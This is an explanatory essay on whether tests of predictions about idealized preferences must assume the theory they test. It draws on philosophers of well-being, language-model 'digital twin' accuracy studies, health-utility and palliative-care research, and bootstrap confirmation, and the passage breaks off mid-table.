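# Circularity in validating predictions of idealized preferences

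## Idealized preferences and how predictions of them are tested

An idealized preference is what a person would want, or would want for themselves, under specified better conditions, such as fuller information, longer reflection or a calmer mood. Philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for someone, and sometimes what is right or what someone has reason to do. An adviser or a computer model can also try to predict such a preference and act on the prediction. Nobody observes an idealized preference, so a tester has to compare the prediction with something observable, usually the person's choice under conditions the tester has picked. Critics charge that picking those conditions already assumes the theory of idealization under test.

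Suppose a hospital in Oslo offers a job to Ines, a pharmacist in Lisbon. Today she wants to turn it down. She wrongly believes the salary would barely cover her rent. She has never spent a winter that far north and has only a vague picture of one. Her brother has told her all week that their parents need her nearby, and she has slept badly. If she knew the real figures, had lived through a Norwegian January and had slept well, she might accept, or she might still refuse, but for better reasons.

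*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two simpler cases of the same gap, in which what someone wants differs from what would benefit them. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In the second, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, but would love it if they tried it.

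### Which conditions count

An idealization theory is an account of which conditions make a person's verdict count, and why. A verdict is the choice or judgment a person makes under stated conditions, which can include information, experience, time for reflection, emotional state, company, and the order in which the person hears the arguments. Five well-known proposals differ a good deal, partly because their authors were trying to explain different things.

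Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) explains moral terms using an ideal observer. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. It has no interests or emotions directed at particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person brings the relevant available information to mind vividly, repeatedly and at suitable moments. Brandt excluded the influence of other people's prestige, evaluative language and artificial rewards.

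Railton (2003) argues that actual wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of consideration in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection that reprints his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, a fully informed Ines has no need to look up rents in Oslo, but she would want the actual Ines to do so. Railton's own example, retold by Zhuang (2025) in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is a man called Lonnie who feels unwell and wants milk. The idealized Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and wants the actual Lonnie to want those.

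In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) proposes a schema on which values are exactly those things that people like us would tend to value under ideal conditions. The schema leaves five questions open, including which conditions are ideal. Lewis answered that conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question, and he took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it.

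Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, sets the most modest conditions. In Williams (1981), *Internal and External Reasons*, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink the mixture, because his desire to drink it depends on a false belief. Williams also allows whatever a person could reach by deliberating from their existing motivations, which include loyalties and projects as well as desires. The person can imagine an outcome more concretely, weigh conflicting aims, or satisfy both by pursuing them in turn. If such deliberation could not lead them to an action, they have no reason of this kind to do it. Owen Wingrave, in Henry James's story, hates everything about military life, and on Williams's account his family's pride in its soldiers gives him no reason to enlist if nothing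 in his own motivations would lead him to do so.

These proposals would idealize Ines in different ways, and any of the differences could turn her "no" into a "yes". Firth's observer would lack her particular attachment to her parents, while Williams would start from it. Brandt would guard against the influence of her brother's prestige. Williams notes that other people's persuasion can help someone see what an option would involve, so on his account her brother might help her. For Lewis, a good description of January darkness could matter more than a correct rent table.

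### Tracking and constituting

A further disagreement is about what an idealized verdict does. On the tracking view, verdicts under good conditions reveal facts about value that hold independently of them, as a careful diagnosis reveals an illness the patient already had. On the constituting view, verdicts under the right conditions make something valuable for the person, as a correctly run vote makes someone president of a club. The voters are not detecting an existing fact about who the president is.

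Sobel describes the constituting view of well-being as the view that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone. Jason Kawall similarly describes ideal observer theories as holding that an ideal observer's favor makes acts right, rather than just detecting that they are. Railton is harder to classify. Sobel lists him among the philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information accounts, but Railton also wants facts about a person's good to hold whether or not anyone believes in them, and he looks for their basis in the person's constitution and circumstances.

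The disagreement affects what a tester can do. If the tracking view is right, Ines's verdict after a good night's sleep is evidence, possibly misleading, about whether Oslo would be good for her. A tester could look for other evidence, such as how similar people fared after moving, and could drop any condition that made verdicts less reliable. On the constituting view, once the conditions are right, there is no further fact for her verdict to get wrong. A tester who changes the conditions is then testing something else, and cannot defend the change by saying it makes her verdicts more accurate. David Enoch based his 2005 challenge to idealizing theories on this difficulty.

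### Predictors, proxies and two kinds of validity

A predictor is whatever produces the prediction, whether a statistical model, a language model that simulates the person, or a human adviser. A proxy is the observable verdict that a tester uses in place of the idealized preference when scoring the predictor. For Ines, a tester might use what she chooses after reading an accurate budget, or what she says after a month's trial in Oslo.

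A case from Zhuang shows why testers need a proxy. David, miserable in a foreign country, feels like turning on the radio, unaware that a music festival is under way near his apartment. Zhuang argues that observers with only descriptive information cannot tell whether the idealized David would want the actual David to go to the festival, because people differ in what they enjoy for its own sake. Knowing that David is a music fan would not settle it either, since some fans go to concerts for the atmosphere.

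Researchers who design psychological tests distinguish two ways of showing that a measure works. Criterion validity is agreement with a measure closer to the truth. For example, a clinic can check a ten-question screening form for depression by comparing its results with long interviews by psychiatrists. Construct validity is fit with theory and with other measures, and researchers rely on it when they have no measure closer to the truth. A new measure of anxiety should rise before examinations and correlate more strongly with other measures of anxiety than with measures of vocabulary. The obvious criterion for idealized preferences would be the idealized person's verdict, but nobody can collect it. A proxy can serve as a criterion only if its conditions are the right ones, or close to them.

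### How researchers score predictions of ordinary answers

Ordinary answers raise no such problem, since the person can supply them. Researchers build a predictor from part of what someone has told them, hide the person's answers to other questions, and count how often the predictor matches the hidden answers. The raw count needs a standard of comparison, because people do not always match themselves. Researchers therefore repeat the questions, often two weeks later, and divide:

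normalized accuracy = (agreement between predictor and person) ÷ (agreement between the person's first and second answers)

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 means the predictor matches a person's answers as well as the person does when answering again two weeks later. If Ines repeats 80 of 100 answers and the predictor matches 68, the score is 68/80, or 0.85.

Scores can exceed 1.0. Suppose Ines answers one question at random, saying "yes" with probability 0.8. Two of her answers then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a predictor that always predicts "yes" matches her with probability 0.80, so its score is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. The denominator measures only how consistent a person's answers are, so someone who is consistently wrong about Norwegian rents still counts as perfectly consistent.

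Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made this approach widely known with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, experiments and economic games for real money, and about two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model then received one participant's material at a time and answered as that participant. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, these simulations matched participants' answers 86% as well as the participants matched their own answers when retested. Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Its baseline simulations gave the person's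 own answer 71.7% of the time, about 88% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a revision that uses a newer model and contains some of the best results so far. The last column divides each average by 79.5%, the rate at which participants matched their own survey answers.

| What the model had to go on | Agreement with the person | Normalized |
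|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Self-reports, with fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 |

A model given only age, gender and similar attributes scores 0.76, so a model can score fairly well just by reflecting how people of a certain kind tend to answer. Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulations matched the generic one (75% agreement) more closely than the individual (61%). Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the individual (73%) more closely than the generic one (64%), which is good evidence that they had captured something about particular people.

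Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used Twin-2K-500 to isolate how a person's answer to a question differs from what respondents in general tend to answer. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of that signal, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered 10%. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model and was not given two-hour interviews, so the result does not contradict the newer figures from Park's group. It does show that a model can score well on average while capturing little that is specific to the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality scores. Many models had low average error, but their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

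Choices with money at stake remain harder to predict than opinions. In the economic games run by Park and colleagues, the simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning cut the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. Ines's decision about Oslo also has real stakes, so a simulation's high score on attitude questions is weak support for its prediction of what she will do.

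It is even weaker support for a prediction of what she would want under better conditions, because all of these scores are based on people's actual answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds simulations from the answers that members of a Dutch panel gave before 2023 and scores them against the same people's later answers. The panel members were older by then, but nobody had corrected their beliefs or given them time to reflect. In a two-week retest, researchers also repeat the questions without trying to improve the conditions.

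Normalized accuracy cannot be calculated for an idealized preference, because there is no idealized answer to compare with the prediction and no second one to measure how stable the first was. A simulation of Ines with a normalized accuracy of 0.95 might correctly predict that she will refuse the job this week, while she is tired and mistaken about the rent. To test whether it also predicts her idealized preference, a tester would have to ask her again under better conditions, and Firth, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams do not all agree on what those conditions are.

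## How the choice of a proxy decides which predictor passes

Before scoring a prediction of what Ines would want, a tester has to decide when to ask her, what to tell her beforehand, and whether to wait until she has lived in Oslo. Critics think the tester cannot make those decisions without relying on the idealization theory that the test was supposed to support. Their argument runs as follows:

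1. Nobody can observe an idealized preference, so a tester has to score predictions of it against a proxy.
2. Every proxy fixes some conditions, because a person always answers with certain information, in a certain mood and at a certain time.
3. Fixing the conditions one way rather than another needs a reason.
4. The only reason available is an idealization theory.
5. So the test assumes the theory.

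Few people would dispute that the target is unobservable or that every proxy fixes some conditions. Someone who asks Ines today has still chosen conditions, including a bad night and a wrong idea of the rent. The need to justify that choice would matter little in practice if each person gave the same verdict under all sensible conditions, but whether they do is an empirical question.

Premise 4 is the most contested. Testers have other reasons for what they do. They ask people two weeks later because it is cheap, or avoid upsetting them because that would be unethical. But while cost and ethics explain why a tester used a proxy, they are no reason to think that the proxy resembles the idealized preference.

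Another possible reason for choosing a briefing, that it leads Ines to the right answer, is circular. The tester would already need to know that answer, and could then score the predictor against it without asking Ines. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe points out that a constituting view of morality faces the same problem. It cannot define the right conditions as the ones in which people get the right results, "on pain of circularity".

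Ben-Moshe's own conditions, which he takes from Adam Smith, are adequate knowledge, impartiality and sympathy. He acknowledges that impartiality is included because people already associate it with morality, but he considers this harmless. This illustrates the critics' point, since the case for the condition comes from a prior view of morality. It also suggests that the critics may have been too hasty, because a test can sometimes rely on part of a theory without guaranteeing that the theory passes.

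### Prediction and authority

Suppose a company announces that its model predicts people's idealized preferences with 86% accuracy. The announcement combines two claims. The prediction claim is that the model correctly predicts what people would decide under certain conditions, C. The authority claim is that what people would decide under C counts as their idealized preference.

Researchers can test the prediction claim by putting people in C, recording their verdicts and counting how many the model predicted correctly. Bringing about C may be expensive or slow, but the test raises no philosophical problem.

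The number of correct predictions has no bearing on the authority claim, because a model can do equally well when the conditions are absurd. Suppose researchers ask 100 people about job offers at three in the morning, after four glasses of wine each, and a model predicts 95 of their answers. The model is excellent at predicting what tired, drunk people say about job offers, but nobody would conclude that those answers are what the 100 people really want. If the researchers instead ask the same people when they are sober and rested, and the model again gets 95, the result seems much more impressive, but only because most people already believed, before seeing the score, that sober, rested verdicts count for more.

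A low score is no better as evidence about authority. The model may be poor, or people's answers under C may vary too much to predict. Such variation can matter, since someone who answers differently every time under C has no single verdict there to serve as an idealized preference. But researchers could learn this without a predictor, by asking the person several times.

### Two predictors and 100 people

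An example shows how much can depend on the authority claim. An employer offers 100 people jobs abroad. Each person reads an accurate briefing, sleeps on it, and calmly answers yes or no to the question "Is this job worth taking?" This verdict is P1. The employer then sends all 100 abroad for a trial year, whatever they answered, and at the end each person answers the same question again. This verdict is P2. The two verdicts differ for 35 people.

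Two predictors, A and B, each made one prediction per person before any of this happened. Their scores are:

| | Matches with P1 (calm and briefed) | Matches with P2 (after a year abroad) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 86 | 61 |
| Predictor B | 63 | 84 |

If P1 is the proxy, A wins by 23. If P2 is the proxy, B wins by 23. To see where the difference comes from, let *u* be the number of correct predictions A made among the 65 people whose two verdicts agree, and let *d* be the number of the other 35 for whom A's prediction matches P1. Since the only possible answers are yes and no, a prediction that misses P1 for one of those 35 people must match P2. That gives two equations:

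*u* + *d* = 86

*u* + (35 − *d*) = 61

Adding them gives 2*u* + 35 = 147, so *u* = 56 and *d* = 30. B's scores also add up to 147, so B is right about 56 of the 65 as well, but *d* is only 7.

| | Correct on the 65 undisputed people | Matches P1 on the disputed 35 | Matches P2 on the disputed 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 56 | 30 | 5 |
| Predictor B | 56 | 7 | 28 |

A and B do equally well on the 65 people whose answer stayed the same, so their ranking depends entirely on the 35 people whose calm, briefed verdict differs from their experienced one.

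Testing 10,000 people in the same proportions would measure both scores more precisely, but the winner would still depend on the proxy. If the tester combined the proxies instead, they would have to justify the weights, even equal ones, because the weights would decide the winner. If P1 gets weight *w* and P2 gets the rest, A scores 61 + 25*w* and B scores 84 − 21*w*. They tie at 73.5 when *w* is one half, A wins when it is higher, and B wins when it is lower.

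Something about the two sets of conditions affected the 35 people in predictable ways. A few differences between P1 and P2 would be normal even without a year abroad, because people do not fully repeat their own answers even when nothing has changed. But A matched P1 for 30 of the 35, and B matched P2 for 28. Both predictors would be very unlikely to do so well if careless answers or chance had produced most of the differences.

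A is good at predicting calm, briefed verdicts, and B at predicting verdicts after a year abroad. For someone like Ines, A might predict that she would refuse and B that she would accept, and both could be right. The predictions conflict only when someone treats one of them as what she would really want, for instance because an adviser has to recommend something to her this week.

### Experience

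The year abroad illustrates a common idea, that people are better judges of an option once they have experienced it. Health economists have good reason to study this, because they need to know how bad it is to live with various conditions. They use this information to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year of poor health as less than a full year. In one method, the time trade-off, they ask people how much life they would give up to avoid a condition. If someone considers ten years with the condition as good as eight years in full health, the condition has a utility of 0.8 for that person.

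Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, applied the method to life with a colostomy, an operation in which surgeons bring part of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. They surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed and their normal bowel function restored. They also recruited 567 members of the public online. Current patients gave life with a colostomy much higher utilities than former patients did, and the former patients' ratings were similar to the public's.

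So "ask people with experience" doesn't specify whether to ask them during the experience or after it. A model that reproduced the public's average answers would score well against former patients and badly against current ones, although both groups have lived with a colostomy. Similarly, Ines could give her verdict in Oslo in February or a year after returning to Lisbon.

It would be easier to choose between the groups if one of them were mistaken. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives. That would be a good reason to discount their ratings, assuming that factual errors disqualify a judgment. Brandt, Railton and Williams would all accept that assumption, so a tester who relied on it would not be favoring one of their views over the others.

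But the survey compared different people, and the former patients may have had something different to remember. In *Happily Hopeless*, a later study, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. They expected people with irreversible colostomies to adapt more fully than people who could still hope for a reversal, and life satisfaction did rise in the first group but not in the second. The former patients in the survey had, by definition, had reversible colostomies, so their low ratings may be fairly accurate memories of a worse experience. In that case, a tester predicting the verdict of someone who faces a permanent colostomy should prefer patients with permanent ones as proxies, simply because they are living with that outcome.

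That still leaves the disagreement between patients and the public, which extends well beyond colostomies. According to *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020), many patients come to rate their quality of life more highly over several years, including people with paraplegia, deafness or rheumatoid arthritis and people who depend on dialysis. The psychologist Kahneman (2008) took this kind of gap as a reason to distrust the public's answers. He argued in a lecture that when researchers ask sighted people to value blindness, "we are measuring fear". But one could also argue that patients rate their lives highly partly because they have lowered their expectations or stopped thinking about what they lost. Each side is making an authority claim, and more surveys of the same two groups would mostly confirm that the groups differ. According to *Making Everyone's Preferences Count*,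 the bodies that assess new treatments have grappled with whose preferences to use.

The choice of proxy can change the advice a patient gets. Suppose surgery offers ten years of life with a colostomy, and radiotherapy offers eight years in full health. If the utility of life with a colostomy is 0.9, surgery is worth 9 QALYs and radiotherapy 8. If the utility is 0.7, surgery is worth only 7 and radiotherapy is the better treatment. A predictor validated against current patients could therefore favor surgery, while one validated against the public could favor radiotherapy.

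### Emotional state and time

Idealization theories often require a calm verdict, and P1 was designed to be calm. The effect of a person's mood on a verdict is easiest to see when researchers ask a serious question many times.

In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues studied cancer patients in a palliative care unit, where staff treat symptoms and no longer try to cure the disease. Of the 585 patients admitted between November 1993 and May 1995, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. According to Psychiatry Online, the researchers gave patients 24 to 48 hours to get used to the ward before approaching them. Carver's commentary on the study, *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), adds that participants had to score at least 21 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard test of cognitive ability.

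Twice a day for the rest of their stay, patients marked a 100-millimeter line that ran from complete will to live to none. They used similar lines to rate pain, anxiety, depression, shortness of breath and other symptoms. The researchers then calculated each patient's median and largest changes in will-to-live ratings over each of four intervals.

| Time between ratings | Median change | Largest change, averaged over patients |
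|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | under 10 mm | 33.1 mm |
| 24 hours | under 10 mm | 35.8 mm |
| 7 days | under 10 mm | 48.8 mm |
| 30 days | under 10 mm | 68.0 mm |

Most of the time, a patient's will to live was much the same as it had been 12 hours or even a month earlier. But at some point during the stay, the average patient's rating moved by a third of the scale within 12 hours. The largest changes probably exaggerate how unstable patients usually were, because someone who gives dozens of ratings has many chances to give two that are far apart, and a careless mark on the line would count as a change. Even so, a patient who seems settled on most days can feel very different on another, and people sometimes make irreversible decisions on such days.

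Suppose one predictor for this ward always predicts the patient's usual rating, while another is worse on ordinary days but good at predicting how far the rating falls on bad nights. If the tester collects ratings at random times, the first predictor will probably win, since bad nights are rare. If the tester collects them when patients are asking to stop treatment, the second may win. Averaging all of a patient's ratings favors the first again, because calm hours outnumber desperate ones. It takes a further argument to show that calm hours should decide the result because they are more common.

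The argument that distress distorts judgment is fairly convincing for some kinds of distress and much less so for others. Chochinov and colleagues found that the main predictors of will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and sense of well-being. Carver notes that anxiety and depression mattered earlier in the stay, and that shortness of breath replaced them as death approached. Many people would set aside a verdict that came from severe depression because they think depression makes everything look worse than it is. But breathlessness is part of what the patient's life is now like. A patient who is breathing easily this afternoon may underestimate how bad the night will be, much as a sighted person may misjudge what it is like to be blind.

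It also matters whether doctors can relieve the breathlessness. If they can't, a verdict the patient gives while breathing easily concerns a life that is no longer available. Freedom from breathlessness could therefore be a sensible condition for patients whose symptom can be relieved but misleading for others.

Like the will to live, a patient's goals and treatment preferences can change. The systematic review *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* found such changes, and found that studies with more assessments were more likely to detect them. In one study it mentions, fewer than a quarter of people changed their goals for care, but they were asked only twice in six years, so the study could not show what happened in between. The retests behind normalized accuracy have a similar limitation. Asking someone twice, two weeks apart, gives a reasonable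 estimate of how consistent their answers are overall, but can easily miss a change of mind that lasts one night.

### Information

Correcting false beliefs seems to be the least controversial part of idealization, but the tester still has to choose which facts to provide. Ines is wrong about the rent in Oslo, and hardly anyone would object to telling her the real figure before asking for her verdict. The tester could also tell her how many hours of daylight Oslo gets in January, how many foreign pharmacists leave within two years, what her parents privately think, and how lonely one particular nurse from Porto was last winter. All of this may be true, but nobody can tell her everything, so the tester needs some standard of relevance to decide what to include. Egonsson, in a book on the view that only rational and fully informed preferences have value for a person, asks how to formulate an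 information requirement and whether it can be neutral.

Brandt tried to find a neutral standard by counting information as relevant to a desire if bringing it to mind would change the desire. This standard depends only on cause and effect, so it seems to spare the tester any judgment about what ought to matter to Ines. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, objects that the definition is circular, because information is relevant if it affects desires, and it will affect desires if it is relevant. Piper imagines someone who wants to drink to oblivion and reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the desire does not change, Brandt's standard makes the information irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, however pertinent it may seem to others. A desire that no information affects counts as rational by default.

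The circularity by itself may not be serious, because Brandt could reply that he is stipulating what "relevant" means, and a stipulation can be trivial without being wrong. Piper's example is more damaging because it shows that the standard rules out the familiar criticism that someone has ignored a fact they should have taken seriously. The standard can also count too much as relevant. If the story of one lonely nurse changes Ines's mind and a reliable survey of 500 foreign workers does not, the story is relevant and the survey is not, though most people designing a briefing would want the opposite.

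A tester might instead define relevant information as whatever bears on the person's own aims. This works well when the aims are clear. If Ines wants to save money, the rent is relevant and the color of the trams is not. But she also wants to be near her parents and to have an interesting career. A briefing focused on the first of these aims might describe her father's health in detail, while one focused on the second might describe the hospital's research program. To decide how much space to give each, the tester would have to decide, in part, how much each aim should count, which is what her verdict was supposed to show.

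Small decisions of this sort can change which predictor passes. In the earlier example, P1 was a "briefed" verdict, and the briefing could have been longer. Suppose a fuller version, with interviews of people who had already moved, changed the answers of just 12 of the 100 people, all cases where A had been right and B wrong. A's score would fall from 86 to 74 and B's would rise from 63 to 75. B would then win, even though everyone was just as calm as before and nobody had gone abroad.

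## When a test may rely on the theory it tests

The critics conclude that the tester assumes the theory under test. How much this weakens the test depends on how the tester assumes the theory. Scientists often use a theory to build the instruments that test it, and the results sometimes refute the theory anyway. Other ways of assuming a theory rule out any result that would count against it.

### Arguing in a circle

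Suppose the employer who sends 100 people abroad claims that their calm, briefed verdicts show what they really want. When asked why, she says that what people really want is whatever they would choose when calm and briefed. Philosophers call this logical circularity, because her reason restates the claim. Anyone who doubts the claim will doubt the reason too, and nothing the 100 people do could affect the argument.

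A less obvious circle appears when someone uses a method to check itself. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can justify the belief that a source of beliefs is reliable. In his best-known case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, someone collects many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, counts how many are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. That conclusion is not among the premises, but the person can only check the beliefs by looking and listening again, and so has to trust the senses to accept the premises. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable. He also saw that this helps little, since a crystal-ball gazer can equally say that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is.

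In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping and considers it illegitimate. A tester would repeat Roxanne's mistake by using P1, the calm and briefed verdict, as the measure of people's idealized preferences when checking how well P1 matches them. P1 would match in every case. So would P2, the verdict after a year abroad, or even a verdict given while tired and drunk, if the tester checked it against itself.

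This kind of reasoning is hard to forbid altogether. Stewart Cohen argues that knowledge of reliability comes too easily on any view that lets a source provide knowledge before people know the source is reliable. But if people had to establish that every source was reliable before trusting it, they would need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and could never begin. Critics of proxies therefore can't reasonably demand that a tester justify every assumption in advance, because no measurement would meet that standard.

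Michael Bergmann separates malignant from benign circularity by asking whether the person has reason to doubt the source. If Roxanne suspects that her gauge is broken, more readings from it cannot remove the suspicion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that doubt can't be the whole explanation, since nobody in Vogel's story doubts the gauge and Roxanne's procedure still seems worthless. This dispute makes little difference for idealization theories, because philosophers already disagree about which conditions are right. A tester who defends a set of conditions using verdicts given under them is therefore in the malignant case.

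*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a more useful kind of self-checking. Believing that a witness is reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic, but listeners can critically examine a rich body of his testimony to judge how reliable he is. This is plausibly because long testimony can contradict itself and so show that the witness is unreliable, whereas Roxanne's check could not have shown that her gauge was.

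### Measuring with the theory under test

Norwood Hanson, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn argued around 1960 that scientists cannot test a theory against evidence without committing themselves to that theory. Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989), in *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*, replied that scientists can avoid this problem if the theory of the apparatus is distinct from the theory of the phenomenon. Franklin (2015), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment*, discusses a case where the two theories overlap, in which an experimenter uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, although the thermometer only works because mercury expands. Franklin suggests calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not depend on the hypothesis. He adds that an experiment described in the language of a theory need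 not give the results the theory predicts.

Water illustrates his point. Between 0°C and 4°C it contracts as it warms, and an experimenter with a mercury thermometer could discover this, even though the thermometer depends on thermal expansion. If mercury contracted when heated, the same thermometer could never reveal it, because the experimenter would read the shrinking column as a falling temperature.

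In his book *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour gave a general account of tests that draw on the theory being tested. He explains in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* that scientists often credit or blame part of a theory for a result, and that he wanted to identify structural criteria that account for this. His method is also called bootstrapping, but it is quite different from Roxanne's.

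Earman and Salmon, in a textbook chapter on the confirmation of hypotheses, illustrate the method with four gases. The chemist can weigh only samples of the gases, but equal volumes at the same temperature and pressure contain the same number of molecules, so the weights of the samples can be used to compare the weights of the molecules. In the table, X is the weight of one mole (a fixed, very large number) of nitrogen molecules, Y that of one mole of oxygen atoms, and Z that of one mole of carbon monoxide molecules.

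| Sample | Weight according to the theory | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | X | 28 g |
| Carbon dioxide | Y + Z | 44 g |
| Nitrous oxide | Y + X | 44 g |
| Carbon monoxide | Z | 28 g |

The chemist uses the other three samples to test the hypothesis about the first. The carbon monoxide gives Z = 28. The carbon dioxide then gives Y = 44 − 28 = 16, and the nitrous oxide gives X = 44 − 16 = 28. The first sample should therefore weigh 28 grams, and it does. Every step of the calculation relied on the theory, but the test could still have counted against the hypothesis. If someone had filled the container with oxygen by mistake, the first sample would have weighed 32 grams.

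Passing such a test does not prove the hypothesis. If an impurity had added 2 grams to both the carbon dioxide and the nitrous oxide, the chemist would have calculated the wrong value for Y (18) but the right value for X (28). The two errors would have canceled out, and the hypothesis would have passed. Glymour therefore recommended testing each hypothesis in several ways.

Douven and Meijs (2006), in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, state the method as a definition. Evidence bootstrap-confirms a theory if it is consistent with the theory and the following holds for each of the theory's hypotheses:

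- The evidence confirms the hypothesis relative to other hypotheses in the theory.
- Relative to those same hypotheses, some other possible evidence would have disconfirmed it.
- The evidence does not disconfirm it relative to any set of hypotheses in the theory.

Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to be used in its own test. David Christensen then found cases that met Glymour's definition of confirmation, but in which confirmation seemed "highly counterintuitive", as Żytkow writes in *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?*. After further criticism, Glymour allowed only other hypotheses to be used in the test. Two hypotheses can still support each other under this rule. In *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, Van Fraassen quotes Glymour's example of seventeenth-century astronomers, who could confirm Kepler's first law of planetary motion only by using his second, and the second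 only by using the first.

Douven and Meijs report that people who first hear of using a theory in its own test often call this patently circular. They answer that if it were, no theory could fail such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* applies the same criterion to Robert Millikan's measurements of electric charge on oil drops. Millikan designed his experiment on the assumption that charge comes in equal units, but he could have found that it had no single stable value. Relying on the theory under test is a serious fault if it guarantees a favorable result, but is often harmless otherwise.

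### What an idealization theory implies about people

Take a theory on which Ines's idealized preference about Oslo is the verdict she would give if she were calm, rested and aware of all the relevant facts. Probably no one could take in all the relevant facts, but a tester can approximate these conditions more closely in stages. Even if the tester follows the theory in every choice, including the briefing, the quiet room and the night's sleep, the theory still has consequences that observation could contradict.

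The first is that Ines has a verdict under these conditions. A form with only "yes" and "no" boxes would hide the lack of a verdict, because someone without one can still tick a box. If everyone without a verdict ticked at random, each of them would give the same answer on two forms half the time. An overall agreement of 75% would then suggest that only half the participants had a verdict. Even that estimate could be too high, since some people remember which box they ticked.

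Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer helps, but Ines might give it because the two options seem exactly equal to her, which would be a kind of verdict. The tester can check this by adding 50 euros a month to the Norwegian salary. If the options were exactly equal, the raise should make her prefer the Norwegian job. If she still can't decide, and also can't when the salary is cut by 50 euros instead, she probably has no verdict to predict.

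The theory refers only to which facts Ines has, so it also implies that the order in which she learns them makes no difference. Suppose a tester gives 400 people the same briefing, with the bad news first for 200 chosen at random and last for the rest. In the first group 124 people accept the job, compared with 96 in the second. If order had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 such trials. The gap of 14 percentage points suggests that at least 14 people in 100 would have answered differently had they heard the facts in the other order. The true number may be higher, since people swayed in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, equal acceptance rates would not prove that order is irrelevant.

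Physicists have used a similar check when testing general relativity with gravitational-wave signals, which they interpret using the theory itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they estimate the properties of the colliding objects once from the low-frequency part of a signal and again from the high-frequency part. A disagreement between the two estimates could indicate that general relativity does not describe the objects adequately.

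A defender of the idealization theory could blame the gap on tired participants who did not take in the last few facts, so that the theory's conditions were never met. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Earman and Salmon recall that when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an unknown planet, which observers soon found. The same kind of explanation failed for Mercury, whose orbit became evidence for Einstein's theory instead. To check for tiredness, the tester can quiz participants on the whole briefing before asking for a verdict. If those who answer every question correctly show the same gap, tiredness is no longer a good explanation for it.

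Finally, the theory implies that verdicts settle as the conditions improve. If Ines changed her mind every time she learned more, there would be no answer to the question of what she would decide with all the facts. Suppose a tester doubles the length of the briefing several times and records how many people change their verdict at each stage. These are two possible results:

| Total hours of briefing | Changed since the previous stage: verdicts settling | Changed since the previous stage: verdicts not settling |
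|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
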